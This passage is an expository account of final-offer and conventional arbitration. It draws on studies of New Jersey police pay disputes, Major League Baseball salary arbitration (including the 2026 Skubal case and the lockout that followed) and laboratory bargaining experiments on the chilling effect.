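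The data also allow a rough check of the gap formula, which puts the offers of risk-neutral parties 2.51 standard deviations apart. Some of the variation in awards comes from differences between towns that both parties could see, so the standard deviation should exclude it. After adjusting for local income growth, previous salaries, taxes and debt, Ashenfelter and Bloom's estimates for final-offer cases are 1.03, 1.39 and 1.07 points for the three years. These imply gaps of 2.6, 3.5 and 2.7 points, while the actual average gaps were 2.1, 1.8 and 2.8. The formula is close for 1980 but gives about twice the actual gap for 1979. Risk aversion would produce an error in that direction.

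### What a hired expert adds

In *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents*, Ashenfelter and Dahl extended the record to 1995 with 896 final-offer cases, most of them about police pay. Employers won 39 percent overall, and their win rate rose towards one half over the period. The gap between the two sides' offers also narrowed. They link much of this to expert agents, usually lawyers, whom each side could hire to help choose the arbitrator, prepare the case and present it.

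Employers won 41 percent of the time when neither side had an agent, 71 percent when only they had one, and 19 percent when only the union did. When both sides had agents, employers won 45 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from the rate with none. Ashenfelter and Dahl found that an agent gave a party an advantage of about 25 percentage points even after holding the average of the two offers constant, so agents do not seem to help only by choosing better final offers. In their model, an agent shifts the award that the arbitrator considers appropriate. The estimated shift is about 2 percentage points of pay, which is more than the median gap between the two offers.

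Each side therefore gains by hiring an agent whatever the other side does, but when both hire one, the gains cancel and both have paid to end up worse off than if neither had. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides had agents in 31 percent of cases in 1978 and in 82 percent by the end of the period. Unions had started using agents earlier, and employers won more often as they caught up. Ashenfelter and Dahl explain this as slow learning about what an agent was worth.

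Some of the unions' early success may therefore have come from better representation, which Ashenfelter and Bloom leave out of their account. Their comparison with conventional cases could not have shown this, because a union's lawyer would presumably have raised conventional awards too. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because parties chose whether to hire an agent, and an employer with a strong case may have been more willing to do so. If the effect is real, two towns with identical finances and police forces could receive different awards because only one had hired a lawyer.

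### Twenty-five invented disputes

Researchers who work from real records see only some of the facts the arbitrator saw. The parties' offers also reflect the facts the researchers missed, so it is difficult to tell whether an arbitrator followed the facts or the offers. Farber and Bazerman avoided this problem by writing 25 imaginary private-sector pay disputes, which they sent to 584 experienced arbitrators. The 64 who returned usable answers had heard an average of 29 interest arbitrations and 886 arbitrations of all kinds. For each dispute, they stated the award they would make under conventional arbitration and then the offer they would choose under the final-offer rule.

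Farber and Bazerman varied seven items across the 25 cases: inflation, raises in comparable contracts, local wages, the present wage, the firm's finances and each side's offer. They set the offers almost independently of the facts to measure the influence of each separately. In one case, a radio company was paying $8.44 an hour, while similar workers in the town earned $8.31 and the national average in the industry was $8.23. Inflation was 11 percent, comparable contracts were giving raises of about 8 percent, and the company's financial outlook was fair. Management offered a 1.4 percent raise and the union demanded 13.2 percent.

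Raises in comparable contracts had the largest effect on the award that arbitrators considered appropriate, followed by local wages and then national wages in the industry. A firm's poor financial condition lowered the appropriate award by 2 to 2.5 points, while good condition raised it by only about half a point. In conventional cases, arbitrators gave most of the weight to the facts, and even more when the offers were far apart.

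The appropriate award was almost the same under conventional and final-offer arbitration. Farber and Bazerman estimated it separately from each set of decisions, and the two estimates differed significantly in only 4 of the 25 cases. Arbitrators whose conventional awards were higher than the facts would predict also tended to favour higher pay when choosing between final offers. The correlation between these personal departures under the two rules was 0.82. Statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the two appropriate awards were identical, but the difference was small in practice.

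The design probably exaggerates this consistency. Each arbitrator chose a final offer immediately after naming a conventional award for the same dispute, and few people would contradict themselves so soon. The respondents were also volunteers who felt able to decide a case from one paragraph. But Ashenfelter and Bloom found much the same consistency between the two rules in real cases, where some towns used one rule and some used the other.

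Arbitrators also disagreed about identical facts. The standard deviation of conventional awards within a single case averaged about 1.75 percentage points, and all the arbitrators chose the same final offer in only 2 cases. They were also reluctant to go outside the parties' offers. About a quarter of conventional awards equalled one side's offer exactly, and 13 percent fell outside the two offers. The researchers had set the offers without regard to the facts, so in some cases both were too high or both too low, and many arbitrators then awarded the less extreme one.

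Bloom, by contrast, found in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes* that conventional arbitrators tended to split the difference between the final offers, with almost no sign that they also used the facts systematically. The two findings may be compatible. When parties know the facts and place their offers around the award they expect, the midpoint already reflects most of what the facts would add, so even an arbitrator who ignored the offers completely would appear to be splitting the difference. Bloom also left much of the variation in awards unexplained, so his result may describe the average of many decisions better than the reasoning in any one.

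Ashenfelter and Bloom had similar trouble finding stable rules in the New Jersey records. Higher taxes and municipal debt reduced awards in 1978 and 1979, but the effect was unclear in 1980. In 1978 and 1980, arbitrators gave smaller raises to forces that were already well paid, but in 1979 they gave those forces larger ones. People they spoke to described arbitrators as "looking up and down the street", meaning that arbitrators followed one another's recent awards.

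### How selection keeps arbitrators alike

Although arbitrators disagreed widely, the way New Jersey chose them before 1996 discouraged them from consistently favoring unions or employers. The commission sent both parties the same list of seven names. Each party struck out three and ranked the other four, and the job went to the person with the best combined ranking. The parties could strike at most six names, so at least one always remained. They split the arbitrator's fee equally.

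An arbitrator with a known preference for one side would lose work under this system, because towns would strike out anyone who regularly awarded a point more than the others, and unions would strike out anyone who regularly awarded a point less. *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas, 2006) attributes to Ashenfelter (1987) the theory that arbitrators who want more cases will make decisions that are unpredictable but come from the same distribution as everyone else's. Economists call such arbitrators *statistically exchangeable*. They may disagree about a particular case, but neither party can expect to do better with one than with another.

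If arbitrators had known leanings, unions would have preferred the ones that employers disliked. Farber and Bazerman report that Bloom and Cavanagh analysed both sides' rankings of arbitrators and found that their preferences were not directly opposed. Farber and Bazerman conclude that some arbitrators had earned a reputation for fairness with both sides. This is good evidence that arbitrators were not partisan, but it also means that the parties saw differences between them. Ashenfelter and Dahl tested the awards themselves for partisanship and could not reject the hypothesis that arbitrators treated employer and union offers alike.

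Evidence also suggests that arbitrators differ from one another in lasting ways. Farber and Bazerman found that some were consistently more generous than others across the 25 cases. Ashenfelter and Bloom estimated a separate average for each of the few arbitrators who had chosen both a union and an employer offer in the same year. Doing so reduced the unexplained variation from 4.9 to 2.9 points in 1980 and from 2.3 to 1.1 in 1978, but made almost no difference in 1979. Selection seems to have removed obviously one-sided arbitrators without making the rest identical.

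The 1996 law weakened this safeguard. If the parties did not agree on an arbitrator, the commission picked one from its panel at random, and neither side could strike out an arbitrator it distrusted. A 2011 amendment ended selection by agreement, so the commission now picks the arbitrator at random. Ashenfelter and Dahl's study ends just before the 1996 change and does not examine its effects.

### What happens after the police lose

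Final-offer arbitration always produces a winner and a loser, who then go back to working together. Mas compared what police did after their union won with what they did after it lost. He matched 383 New Jersey pay awards in 255 towns, from 1978 to 1995, with monthly FBI data on crimes that police had *cleared*, meaning that they had arrested at least one suspect. He measured how clearances changed from the year before each ruling to the year after, and added 197 towns that never went to arbitration to estimate statewide trends.

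The comparison assumes that towns where the union won and towns where it lost would otherwise have followed similar paths. The theory of final offers gives a reason to expect this, because both offers already take the facts into account and the result depends on the arbitrator's unpredictable judgement. Before the rulings, monthly clearances averaged 119 per 100,000 residents in towns where the union later won and 122 in towns where it later lost, and the trends did not visibly differ.

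After the rulings, monthly clearances per 100,000 residents rose by about 6 where the police had won and fell by about 10 where they had lost. The difference of 15.7 (standard error 3.8) is 12 percent of the average. It became clear after about four months and lasted for roughly a year, by which time it added up to more than 225 clearances per 100,000 residents. Arrests for murder and rape did not change noticeably. The difference came from assault, robbery and property crime, where officers have more choice about how much effort to make.

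Court records suggest that the quality of police work changed too. Mas could follow people arrested for serious offences in the period around 40 of the awards. Their chance of conviction did not depend on the ruling. But after allowing for the offence charged, their chance of imprisonment rose from the year before by 5.4 percentage points more in towns where the police had won than where they had lost. Among those convicted, the average sentence also rose by about 0.4 years more where the police had won. Mas suggests that officers who had lost collected less evidence or gave prosecutors less help. This part of the study covers only a few years and a small share of the awards.

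Reported crime rose by about 5.5 percent after union losses, mostly because of property crime. Mas rightly treats this result more cautiously, since the increase in losing towns is only marginally significant and the difference between losing and winning towns could easily be due to chance.

Several ordinary explanations do not fit. The number of officers did not change significantly in winning towns relative to losing ones. Police turnover is low, and union contracts kept towns from replacing less skilled officers with better ones whom higher pay might attract. The raises also cannot easily explain so large a response, since every force received one and the two offers differed by only about 1.5 points on average.

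The gap between the raise and the union's demand did matter when the police lost. Each additional percentage point was associated with about 10 fewer clearances a month per 100,000 residents. Two losing forces with the same 5 percent raise would therefore behave differently if one had asked for 6 percent and the other for 7. Among forces that won, it made no difference how far the award exceeded the employer's offer. This matches loss aversion, the tendency to react more strongly to falling short of a reference point than to exceeding it.

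The evidence on how the size of a loss affects police is weaker than the evidence on the effect of winning or losing. The arbitrator's choice between two offers is close to random, but the union decides how much to demand, and a force that asks for much more than its employer offers may already be angrier. Gaps between offers also shrank over the years, although Mas found that controlling for time trends did not change the main results.

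A binding award ended the legal dispute over pay, but the officers still felt they had deserved more. They judged the raise against what their union had demanded, even after a neutral arbitrator had rejected that demand. Mas treats the demand as a measure of what the officers thought was fair, since a union goes to arbitration because it considers the employer's offer unfair. He also accepts that they may have felt either insulted or simply disappointed. A good written explanation of the award might ease a sense of insult, but disappointment would call for lowering expectations beforehand, as Mas advises employers to do.

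Towns do not seem to have allowed for this when they bargained. Mas estimates that a typical town that refused to settle was unwilling to pay $75,000 to prevent about 154 reported crimes, or $487 for each. Either the crimes were minor or the town's negotiators had not foreseen how officers would react to losing. A town that did foresee it would have another reason to settle, and the contract zone would be wider than one calculated from wages alone. Mas studied only final-offer awards, so it is unknown whether officers would have reduced their effort by less after a compromise award from a conventional arbitrator.

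## Baseball salaries: final offers in practice

Major League Baseball uses the same final-offer rule that New Jersey used for police pay, but each award sets one player's salary for one season instead of the pay of a whole force. The player's and the club's offers usually become public, even in cases that later settle. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Baseball Negotiations* (2002) dates the system to the labour agreement of 1973 and attributes the work stoppages of 1985 and 1990 to disputes over who could use it.

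Salary arbitration covers the middle years of a career. A newer player has little choice but to accept what his club offers, as long as it meets the league minimum, which was $780,000 in 2026. A player with six years of service can become a free agent and sign with any club. Under the 2022–2026 Basic Agreement, the contract between the league and the MLB Players Association, a player with at least three but less than six years of service could take his salary to arbitration without the club's consent. So could "Super Twos", the most experienced 22 percent of players with between two and three years of service, if they had spent at least 86 days in the major leagues the season before.

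### From the January figures to the ruling

On a fixed date in January, the union and the league exchanged one salary figure from each unsigned player and one from his club. Neither figure had to match their offers in earlier talks. The player and club could settle at any time before a ruling. If they hadn't settled by late January or February, they went to a hearing before three arbitrators from a group that the union and the league chose together each year. Each side had an hour to present its case and half an hour for rebuttal. The panel had to choose one of the two figures, normally within a day, and gave no reasons.

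The agreement listed what the arbitrators should consider: the player's performance in the past season, the length and consistency of his career, his past pay, any physical or mental defects, the club's recent record and attendance, and the salaries of comparable players. They could weigh each factor as they saw fit. For most players, they had to pay particular attention to the contracts of players with at most one more year of service. Players with five or more years were exempt from this limit, and any player could argue that a special accomplishment justified a wider comparison. The panel also received a table of every major-league salary and had to consider all comparable players, so that neither side could rely on one unusual contract.

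The agreement excluded the finances of the player and the club, salaries in other sports, press comments, and any offers made before arbitration. These exclusions remove much of the disagreement over standards that made the police cases hard to predict. Unlike an arbitrator in New Jersey, a baseball panel does not consider ability to pay. According to CBS Sports' *MLB arbitration*, salaries generally follow those of comparable players with the same length of service.

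Keeping earlier offers from the panel also makes it safer to concede in negotiation. A club that offers $5 million in December can still file $4.5 million in January, and the panel will never learn of the higher offer. If panels could see earlier offers, each side would have reason to hold back, because the arbitrators might treat its last concession as the starting point. This worry is one source of the chilling effect.

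### Tarik Skubal and the Detroit Tigers

Tarik Skubal, a pitcher for the Detroit Tigers, won the American League's Cy Young Award for best pitcher in both 2024 and 2025. For 2026 he filed for $32 million and the Tigers filed at $19 million. The $13 million gap was the largest in the history of baseball arbitration. *3 takeaways from arbitration deadline* (2026), an article on the league's website, explained before the hearing that the midpoint, $25.5 million, was the figure that mattered. Skubal's side had to show only that he was worth more than that, not that he was worth $32 million.

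The two sides relied on different comparisons. The previous record salary for a pitcher eligible for arbitration was David Price's $19.75 million with the Tigers in 2015, and the club's figure was just below it. Skubal had five years of service, so his agent, Scott Boras, could compare him with free agents. According to the Associated Press' *Tarik Skubal wins salary arbitration case, will be paid record $32 million* (2026), Boras cited Blake Snell's contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers, which averages $36.4 million a year. The panel heard the case on 4 February and chose Skubal's figure the next day. According to CBS Sports, this was a raise of $21.85 million, and no pitcher in arbitration had previously received a raise of more than $9.6 million.

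The gap formula sets the $13 million gap equal to 2.51 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about $5.2 million around an expected salary of $25.5 million. If the formula's assumptions hold, a panel would have thought $32 million or more appropriate only about one time in ten. The award shows that the panel thought Skubal's salary should be above $25.5 million, but arbitrators give no reasons, so nobody outside the panel knows how far above.

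One case cannot test the formula, because the formula gives a standard deviation for any gap between the offers. A test needs a separate measure of how uncertain the parties were. Ashenfelter and Bloom took their measure from conventional arbitration awards, which baseball does not have. If either side feared losing, it would have moved its offer closer to the other side's, so the gap would understate the uncertainty.

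The assumption of a single most likely salary is also doubtful in Skubal's case. Suppose the panel was equally likely to compare him with earlier pitchers in arbitration, which would point to about $20 million, or with free agents, which would point to about $31 million. The smallest gap the formula then gives is almost $23 million, however widely opinions spread around each figure. A gap of $13 million could therefore come from risk-neutral parties who expected a salary in the middle, or from risk-averse parties who did not know which comparison the panel would accept.

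Both sides probably also cared about more than one season's pay. CBS Sports expected the award to raise salaries for the few later pitchers with similar records, and Boras said the case was about players' rights under the labour agreement. A club that wants to protect a precedent may file a lower figure than one that wants to minimise the average award.

In December 2026, CityNews' *MLB says it is locking out players* (2026) reported that Skubal had signed as a free agent with the New York Mets for $450 million over nine years, or $50 million a year. He had pitched another season by then, and a nine-year contract involves different risks from a one-year salary. But the contract makes his comparison with free agents look reasonable.

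### Which cases reach a hearing

About 150 players signed with their clubs on deadline day in 2026, and 18 exchanged figures. theScore's *2026 Major League Baseball Salary Arbitration Winners and Losers* (2026) lists 12 rulings, eight for the player and four for the club, so the other six players presumably settled. About 7 percent of the players unsigned going into deadline day therefore got a ruling. Settlement has long been the usual result, and *Final-Offer Arbitration and Risk Aversion in Bargaining* puts it at more than 80 percent of the negotiations that could go to arbitration. The number of players exchanging figures was 33 in 2023, 23 in 2024 and 17 in 2025.

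The table lists all 18 players by the size of the gap relative to the midpoint of the two figures.

| Player, club | Player's figure ($m) | Club's figure ($m) | Gap as share of midpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarik Skubal, Detroit | 32.000 | 19.000 | 51% | Player won |
| Yainer Diaz, Houston | 4.500 | 3.000 | 40% | Player won |
| Graham Ashcraft, Cincinnati | 1.750 | 1.250 | 33% | Player won |
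| Eric Lauer, Toronto | 5.750 | 4.400 | 27% | Club won |
| Edwin Uceta, Tampa Bay | 1.525 | 1.200 | 24% | Player won |
| Kyle Bradish, Baltimore | 3.550 | 2.875 | 21% | Player won |
| Kris Bubic, Kansas City | 6.150 | 5.150 | 18% | Player won |
| Bryce Miller, Seattle | 2.625 | 2.250 | 15% | No ruling |
| William Contreras, Milwaukee | 9.900 | 8.550 | 15% | No ruling |
| Calvin Faucher, Miami | 2.050 | 1.800 | 13% | Club won |
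| Isaac Paredes, Houston | 9.950 | 8.750 | 13% | No ruling |
| Keegan Akin, Baltimore | 3.375 | 2.975 | 13% | Club won |
| Vinnie Pasquantino, Kansas City | 4.500 | 4.000 | 12% | No ruling |
| Reid Detmers, Los Angeles Angels | 2.925 | 2.625 | 11% | Club won |
| Dylan Lee, Atlanta | 2.200 | 2.000 | 10% | Player won |
| Cade Cavalli, Washington | 0.900 | 0.825 | 9% | No ruling |
| Joe Ryan, Minnesota | 6.350 | 5.850 | 8% | No ruling |
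| Tyler Stephenson, Cincinnati | 6.800 | 6.550 | 4% | Player won |

Apart from Skubal's, every gap was $1.5 million or less, and the median was $500,000, or about 14 percent of the midpoint. If the gap formula holds, the parties' uncertainty about a panel's opinion typically had a standard deviation of about 5 or 6 percent of salary. Skubal's gap was less unusual as a share of salary than in dollars, since Diaz and the Houston Astros differed by 40 percent though they were only $1.5 million apart.

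The seven widest gaps all led to a ruling, while six of the eleven narrower ones settled. Hearings therefore involved less typical disputes, in which the offers were generally further apart than in the cases that settled. The 150 or so players who signed on deadline day never exchanged figures, so their final offers cannot be compared with the rest. The rule may have made their demands reasonable. They may also have had little to disagree about, because a comparable player had already signed at an obvious price.

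Players won six of the seven cases with the widest gaps between the two figures, so in those six the panel's view was closer to the player's figure than to the club's. If the panels were neutral, this is weak evidence that the clubs were the less reasonable side, since there were only seven cases. The players' overall record of eight wins in twelve is also consistent with an even contest, because a fair coin gives at least eight heads in twelve tosses about a fifth of the time.

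### What studies of the offers have found

The longer record suggests that players can also cause bargaining to fail. In *The Causes of Bargaining Failure*, Farmer, Pecorino and Stango (2004) compared final offers with salaries and playing statistics for players eligible for arbitration in 1990–93. They found that aggressive offers by players triggered arbitration. This is evidence of selection, since players who asked for more than their record supported were more likely to end up in front of a panel. The final-offer rule therefore did not stop some players from making such demands, although the risk of losing should have discouraged them.

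It is harder to say why players made aggressive demands. They may have been overconfident, known something about their own value that the statistics did not show, or had a taste for risk. Each explanation would produce more hearings, but only overconfidence would make the demands unreasonable in the ordinary sense.

Faurot and McAllister (1992), in *Salary Arbitration and Pre-Arbitration Negotiation in Major League Baseball*, studied what influenced arbitrators' decisions in cases from 1984 to 1991. Several criteria in the labour agreement had statistically significant effects: the player's previous season, the length and consistency of his career, his previous pay and his club's recent performance. The player's position also mattered, although the agreement did not mention it. This is good evidence that arbitrators followed the agreed standards, so a club or player who files a figure far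 from what those standards support runs a real risk of losing.

However, Faurot and McAllister's method cannot show whether the offers were reasonable, because they assumed that each player filed the figure that would maximise the average award and each club filed the one that would minimise it. They used this assumption to estimate what arbitrators wanted. In their data, an overconfident player would look like one who had correctly judged that the arbitrators were generous.

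They also assumed that predictably biased arbitrators never hear cases, because one side vetoes them. Fink (2023), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, examined baseball arbitrators' decisions under the related hypothesis that arbitrators are exchangeable. It found an apparent bias towards players, which was consistent across arbitrators and which the players' popularity did not explain. One suggested explanation is that arbitrators prefer to divide the wins evenly. If clubs tend to file the more moderate figures, they should win more than half the time, so a panel that split the cases evenly would appear to favour players. An arbitrator who needs the approval of both the union and the league to return next year has some reason to do this. Such a habit would weaken the incentive to file a reasonable figure, since a moderate club would gain less from doing so.

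Other studies compare the salaries that panels impose with the ones that parties negotiate. Because a panel cannot choose the middle, winners should in theory earn more, and losers less, than similar players who settle. Burgess and Marburger concluded in 1993 that arbitrated salaries were of low quality, and a later study, *Firm Behavior Under Conditions of Final Offer Arbitration*, reaffirms their findings. It uses the publicly filed figures, which show what a panel would have had to choose between even when the player and club settled. These findings do not show that the offers were unreasonable, since in the Brams and Merrill model even well-placed offers usually miss the appropriate award.

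Hill and Jolly (2014), in *Negotiated Settlement under MLB Final-Offer Salary Arbitration System*, studied salaries from the 2007–2010 seasons that players and clubs agreed on without a ruling. Hitters who filed for arbitration earned 25 percent more, and pitchers who filed earned 14 percent more. Hitters who went on to exchange figures with their clubs gained a further 7 percent, but pitchers did not. The gains from filing suggest that the prospect of a panel raises pay even when no panel rules. The further gain for hitters is less encouraging for Stevens's argument, because if hitters do better by waiting until the figures are public, they have a reason to concede less before then. Some of that gain may instead reflect which hitters chose to wait, if they had better cases than their statistics suggested.

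A hearing could also damage the relationship between a player and his club. The club has to argue that its player is worth less than he thinks, which CBS Sports gives as a reason both sides avoid hearings. The police in Mas's study made fewer arrests after losing, so a similar effect in baseball would not be surprising. A 2014 discussion paper by Budd and co-authors compared how players performed, and how long they stayed with their clubs, after voluntary and imposed settlements. They found clear evidence that imposed settlements were not better than voluntary ones, but mixed evidence for the common belief that voluntary settlements produce better relationships.

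### Refusing to negotiate after the figures are in

Under the Basic Agreement, a player and club could still settle after they exchanged figures. But some clubs, including the Tigers, refuse to negotiate a one-year contract from that point on, a policy known in baseball as "file and trial". The policy made a hearing with Skubal almost certain once the two sides missed the deadline.

The policy changes the purpose of a filed figure. Suppose a player and a club both expect a panel to consider about $5 million appropriate, with a standard deviation of $0.4 million. The best figures for a hearing are about $4.5 million from the club and $5.5 million from the player. If the club will bargain after filing, however, and such talks usually end halfway between the two figures, the player can raise the likely settlement from $5 million to $5.25 million by filing $6 million. At a hearing, the same demand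 would reduce his chance of winning from 50 to 27 percent and the average award from $5 million to about $4.9 million. A player who is confident of settling therefore has the same reason to exaggerate as a union facing an arbitrator who splits the difference.

If the club refuses to talk, the player can no longer settle halfway and does best by filing $5.5 million. The club also has to file a figure it can defend in front of a panel. File and trial should therefore make filed figures more reasonable. It also removes the chance to gain by waiting, and Hill and Jolly's 7 percent premium for hitters may represent such a gain.

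The drawback of file and trial is that the two sides can no longer settle once they know each other's offers, except by agreeing on a contract for several years. Nolan Arenado and the Colorado Rockies did that in 2019, when he requested $30 million and then signed for $260 million over eight years. Stevens expected the parties to close the last gap themselves, and Wisconsin's procedure let each side amend its offer after seeing the other's.

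The policy is a *commitment*, a limit that a club openly places on its own later choices. It pushes players to sign before the deadline only if they believe the club will keep to it, even when a compromise would obviously be cheaper. This may explain some of the hearings over small amounts. In 2026 a panel had to decide whether Stephenson should earn $6.8 million or $6.55 million, a difference of less than 4 percent. Clubs that follow the policy accept a few hearings that would otherwise be pointless, to persuade other players that they will not give in later.

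### The agreement expires

The labour agreement that set these rules expired on 1 December 2026. In May, according to Fox Sports' *MLB Players Propose Expanded Free Agency and Higher Minimum Pay*, the union had proposed doubling the Super Two class from 22 to 44 percent of players with between two and three years of service. Clubs would have had to offer every player eligible for arbitration at least $3 million. The proposal would also have guaranteed the salaries that panels awarded and counted some of the salaries used for comparison at 120 percent of their value.

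These changes would have affected incentives as well as the number of players. In nine of the 18 cases in 2026, the club's figure was below $3 million, and in seven of those the player's was too, so those seven players would have had nothing to arbitrate. The guarantee would have removed one reason for players to settle. Under the expired agreement, a player who settled before the hearing was entitled to his full salary if the club released him for poor play before Opening Day, but a player whose salary was set by a panel was not.

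The owners wanted a salary cap, a limit on each club's total payroll. In November they proposed a cap of $258.2 million and a minimum payroll of $180.2 million, starting in 2028, according to Fox Sports' *MLB Proposes Delaying Salary Cap Start Until 2028 In Talks With Players* (2026). The players have said they will never accept a cap. FanSided's opinion article *MLB owners prove yet again they care more about a buck* reported that an earlier version of the owners' plan would leave arbitration unchanged. Even if the rules stayed the same, under a cap a large award to one player would leave his club less to spend on the others. The expired agreement barred panels from considering the existing tax on high payrolls, and they would presumably have to ignore the cap as well.

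Owners and players ended their 25th bargaining session on 1 December without agreement. The owners locked out the players at 12:01 the next morning, suspending signings and trades, according to WPXI's *MLB owners lock out players after CBA expires; 2027 season at risk* (2026). *Without agreement on new CBA, MLB commences lockout* (2026), the league's notice, gave no date for further talks. The season is due to start in late March 2027. The expired agreement lists no date for exchanging salary figures after January 2026, so players who would be eligible for arbitration in 2027 do not know when or under what rules they will file.

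The league and the union have let neutral arbitrators set individual salaries for half a century, yet they settle their collective contract through lockouts and strikes. For individual salaries, they had already agreed on a standard for the arbitrators to apply, the pay of comparable players. They have no agreed standard for a salary cap, so an arbitrator would have to choose the standard as well as the number. The owners justify a cap as fair to clubs in smaller cities, while the players see it as a limit on what they can earn.

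### Hockey and the conventional rule

The National Hockey League also has salary arbitration, but it uses the conventional rule. If a panel had thought Skubal should get $26 million, the baseball rule would have given him $32 million. A hockey arbitrator who followed the facts alone would have awarded $26 million, and one who gave equal weight to the facts and the midpoint of the offers would have awarded $25.75 million. The hockey rule produces a better award here, but giving any weight to the midpoint rewards exaggerated offers.

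Major League Baseball is the only major North American sports league without a salary cap. In hockey, the cap may affect both what a club offers and how willing it is to risk a hearing, so comparing settlement rates in the two sports would not show which arbitration rule encourages agreement.

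## Laboratory bargaining: whether arbitration discourages settlement

Hockey and baseball differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which arbitration rule encourages agreement. In a laboratory, researchers can give every pair of bargainers the same money to divide and the same arbitrator, and change only the rule that applies when they fail to agree. This lets them test the chilling argument one step at a time.

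### The steps of the chilling argument

The argument starts with the cost of disagreement. In *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*, Bazerman and Farber write the contract zone of a risk-neutral union and employer as

contract zone = union's cost of disagreement + employer's cost of disagreement − (outcome the union expects − outcome the employer expects)

The union that expected 7 percent and the city that expected 4 had no contract zone when a hearing would cost each side only half a point. If failing to agree would instead lead to a strike that costs each side the equivalent of 3 points of pay, the union will accept anything above 4 percent and the city will pay anything below 7, which gives them a contract zone of 3 points despite their different expectations.

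Concessions made in the talks may lower a party's award. An arbitrator who splits the difference rewards whichever side concedes less. Even one who follows the facts may learn at the hearing what each side offered earlier. Bazerman and Farber describe a union whose best offer to an arbitrator is 10 percent, although it would settle for 6 to avoid a hearing. It may hesitate to suggest 8 in the talks, because if they fail, the employer can tell the arbitrator that the union was ready to take 8. Both sides therefore hold back, and as each sees the other doing so, it becomes less sure of a settlement and further concessions look riskier.

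Stevens's final-offer rule is meant to break this chain by making disagreement riskier, since either side can lose outright, and by preventing the arbitrator from splitting the difference. But an employer can still quote the union's earlier concessions unless a rule of evidence forbids it, such as baseball's ban on telling the panel about previous offers. Civil courts likewise exclude evidence of settlement offers, and in 1977 Hoyt Wheeler proposed the same protection for labour disputes under the name "closed-offer arbitration".

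### Ashenfelter's experiment

Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, replaced the arbitrator with random draws of a "fair" award. The draws came from the same distribution under every rule, which represented the range of opinions in a pool of real arbitrators. Under conventional arbitration the number drawn became the award, while under the final-offer rule the award was whichever offer was closer to that number. A third rule, tri-offer arbitration, added a fact-finder's recommendation to the possible awards, much as Iowa does.

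*Interest Arbitration Impasse Rates* (Ricketson, 2013), a University of Rhode Island seminar paper, describes the sessions, in which pairs bargained for 20 rounds. One group never had arbitration, and both members of a pair received nothing if they failed to agree. The other three groups each bargained under one of the three rules, which took effect after the tenth round. The bargainers saw a list of previous awards, but nobody told them how the arbitrator reached a decision.

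Disputes rose substantially between the two halves of the session in the three groups with arbitration and did not change in the group without it. Ashenfelter and colleagues treat this as confirmation of the chilling effect. The dispute rate under final-offer arbitration was at least as high as under conventional arbitration, so they found no evidence that Stevens's rule removes the effect. They also varied the spread of the conventional awards, and pairs who faced a less predictable arbitrator had fewer disputes, as Farber's theory predicts for people who dislike risk.

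The groups that would later have arbitration already had more disputes than the control group in the first ten rounds. Ricketson suggests that they may have included bolder bargainers by chance, or may have started holding back in anticipation of arbitration. The increase within each group is therefore better evidence of arbitration's effect than the difference between groups.

Ricketson also reports the experimenters' explanation for why final offers did poorly. Bargainers under that rule tended to come closer together but still failed to agree, because each thought its own offer was slightly more reasonable and would win. If so, whether final offers reduce the chilling effect depends on how one measures it. The rule helped by Downie's measure, the remaining distance between the parties, but each of those pairs still needed an arbitrator.

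### Dickinson's experiment

Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, noticed a flaw in this comparison. Bargainers under conventional arbitration saw 100 numbers drawn from the arbitrator's distribution, while those under the final-offer rule saw pairs of past offers and which one had won. Past offers do not show the arbitrator's most extreme opinions, so the second group may have thought the arbitrator more predictable and had less reason to settle. In his own experiment, everyone saw a table of 100 draws.

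Dickinson recruited 48 pairs of students at Utah State University. In each of 20 two-minute rounds, a pair could divide $2 by agreeing on a number. At 500 they split the money equally. Each unit above 500 moved half a cent from player A to player B, and each unit below moved half a cent the other way. Neither player knew the other's payoffs, and they could exchange only numbers, through a computer. Each pair played five rounds without arbitration, five with conventional arbitration, five with final-offer arbitration and five with the combined rule of Brams and Merrill, in varying order. The arbitrator's figure came from a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 60.

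Player A earns nothing at 700 and player B earns nothing at 300, so without arbitration both prefer any number between 300 and 700 to losing the money. With arbitration, two risk-neutral players who read the table correctly both expect an average award of 500. Since a hearing is free, they gain nothing by settling, and 500 is the only point in their contract zone.

The pairs disagreed less often without arbitration than under any of the three kinds of arbitration. They earned an average of $18.92 each, and would have averaged $20 if they had always agreed in the five rounds without arbitration, the only rounds in which they could lose money by disagreeing. If Dickinson paid no attendance fee, they failed to agree in about a fifth of those rounds.

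Conventional arbitration had the lowest dispute rate, followed by final-offer arbitration and then the combined rule. The evidence for a difference between conventional and final-offer arbitration is fairly weak. In a simple comparison, chance would produce a difference that large about 13 percent of the time. That figure is 4 percent in Dickinson's basic statistical model and 24 percent when the model includes the pair's history and characteristics. The combined rule had a significantly higher dispute rate than conventional arbitration in the simple comparison, and was statistically indistinguishable from final-offer arbitration.

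In theory, the combined rule should have drawn both offers to 500, but the players' final offers under it were about as far apart as under the ordinary final-offer rule. Dickinson reports that final offers in these experiments, including Ashenfelter's, were about 2.5 standard deviations apart on average, almost exactly what the gap formula predicts. But he also found that the offers differed little between procedures, even though the formula applies only to final-offer arbitration. The players may have demanded a fixed share of the money whatever the rule, in which case the agreement with the formula is largely a coincidence.

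Two other variants have had mixed results:

- Dickinson (2004), in *Bargaining Outcomes with Double-Offer Arbitration*, found about as many disputes under that rule as under conventional arbitration, although pairs who had used it were not more likely to use it again.
- *Amended* final-offer arbitration is the family of rules descended from Zeng's, in which the losing offer determines the size of the award. *Experimental studies of arbitration mechanisms and two-sided markets*, a dissertation, tested a version that penalises the loser in proportion to the distance between the losing offer and the arbitrator's figure. It produced more agreements than the ordinary final-offer rule, but agreement was still low overall.

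*Alternative dispute resolution*, Dickinson's 2014 review for IZA World of Labor, concludes that some of these new procedures improve on final-offer arbitration, but none has clearly done better than conventional arbitration.

### What a random number cannot do

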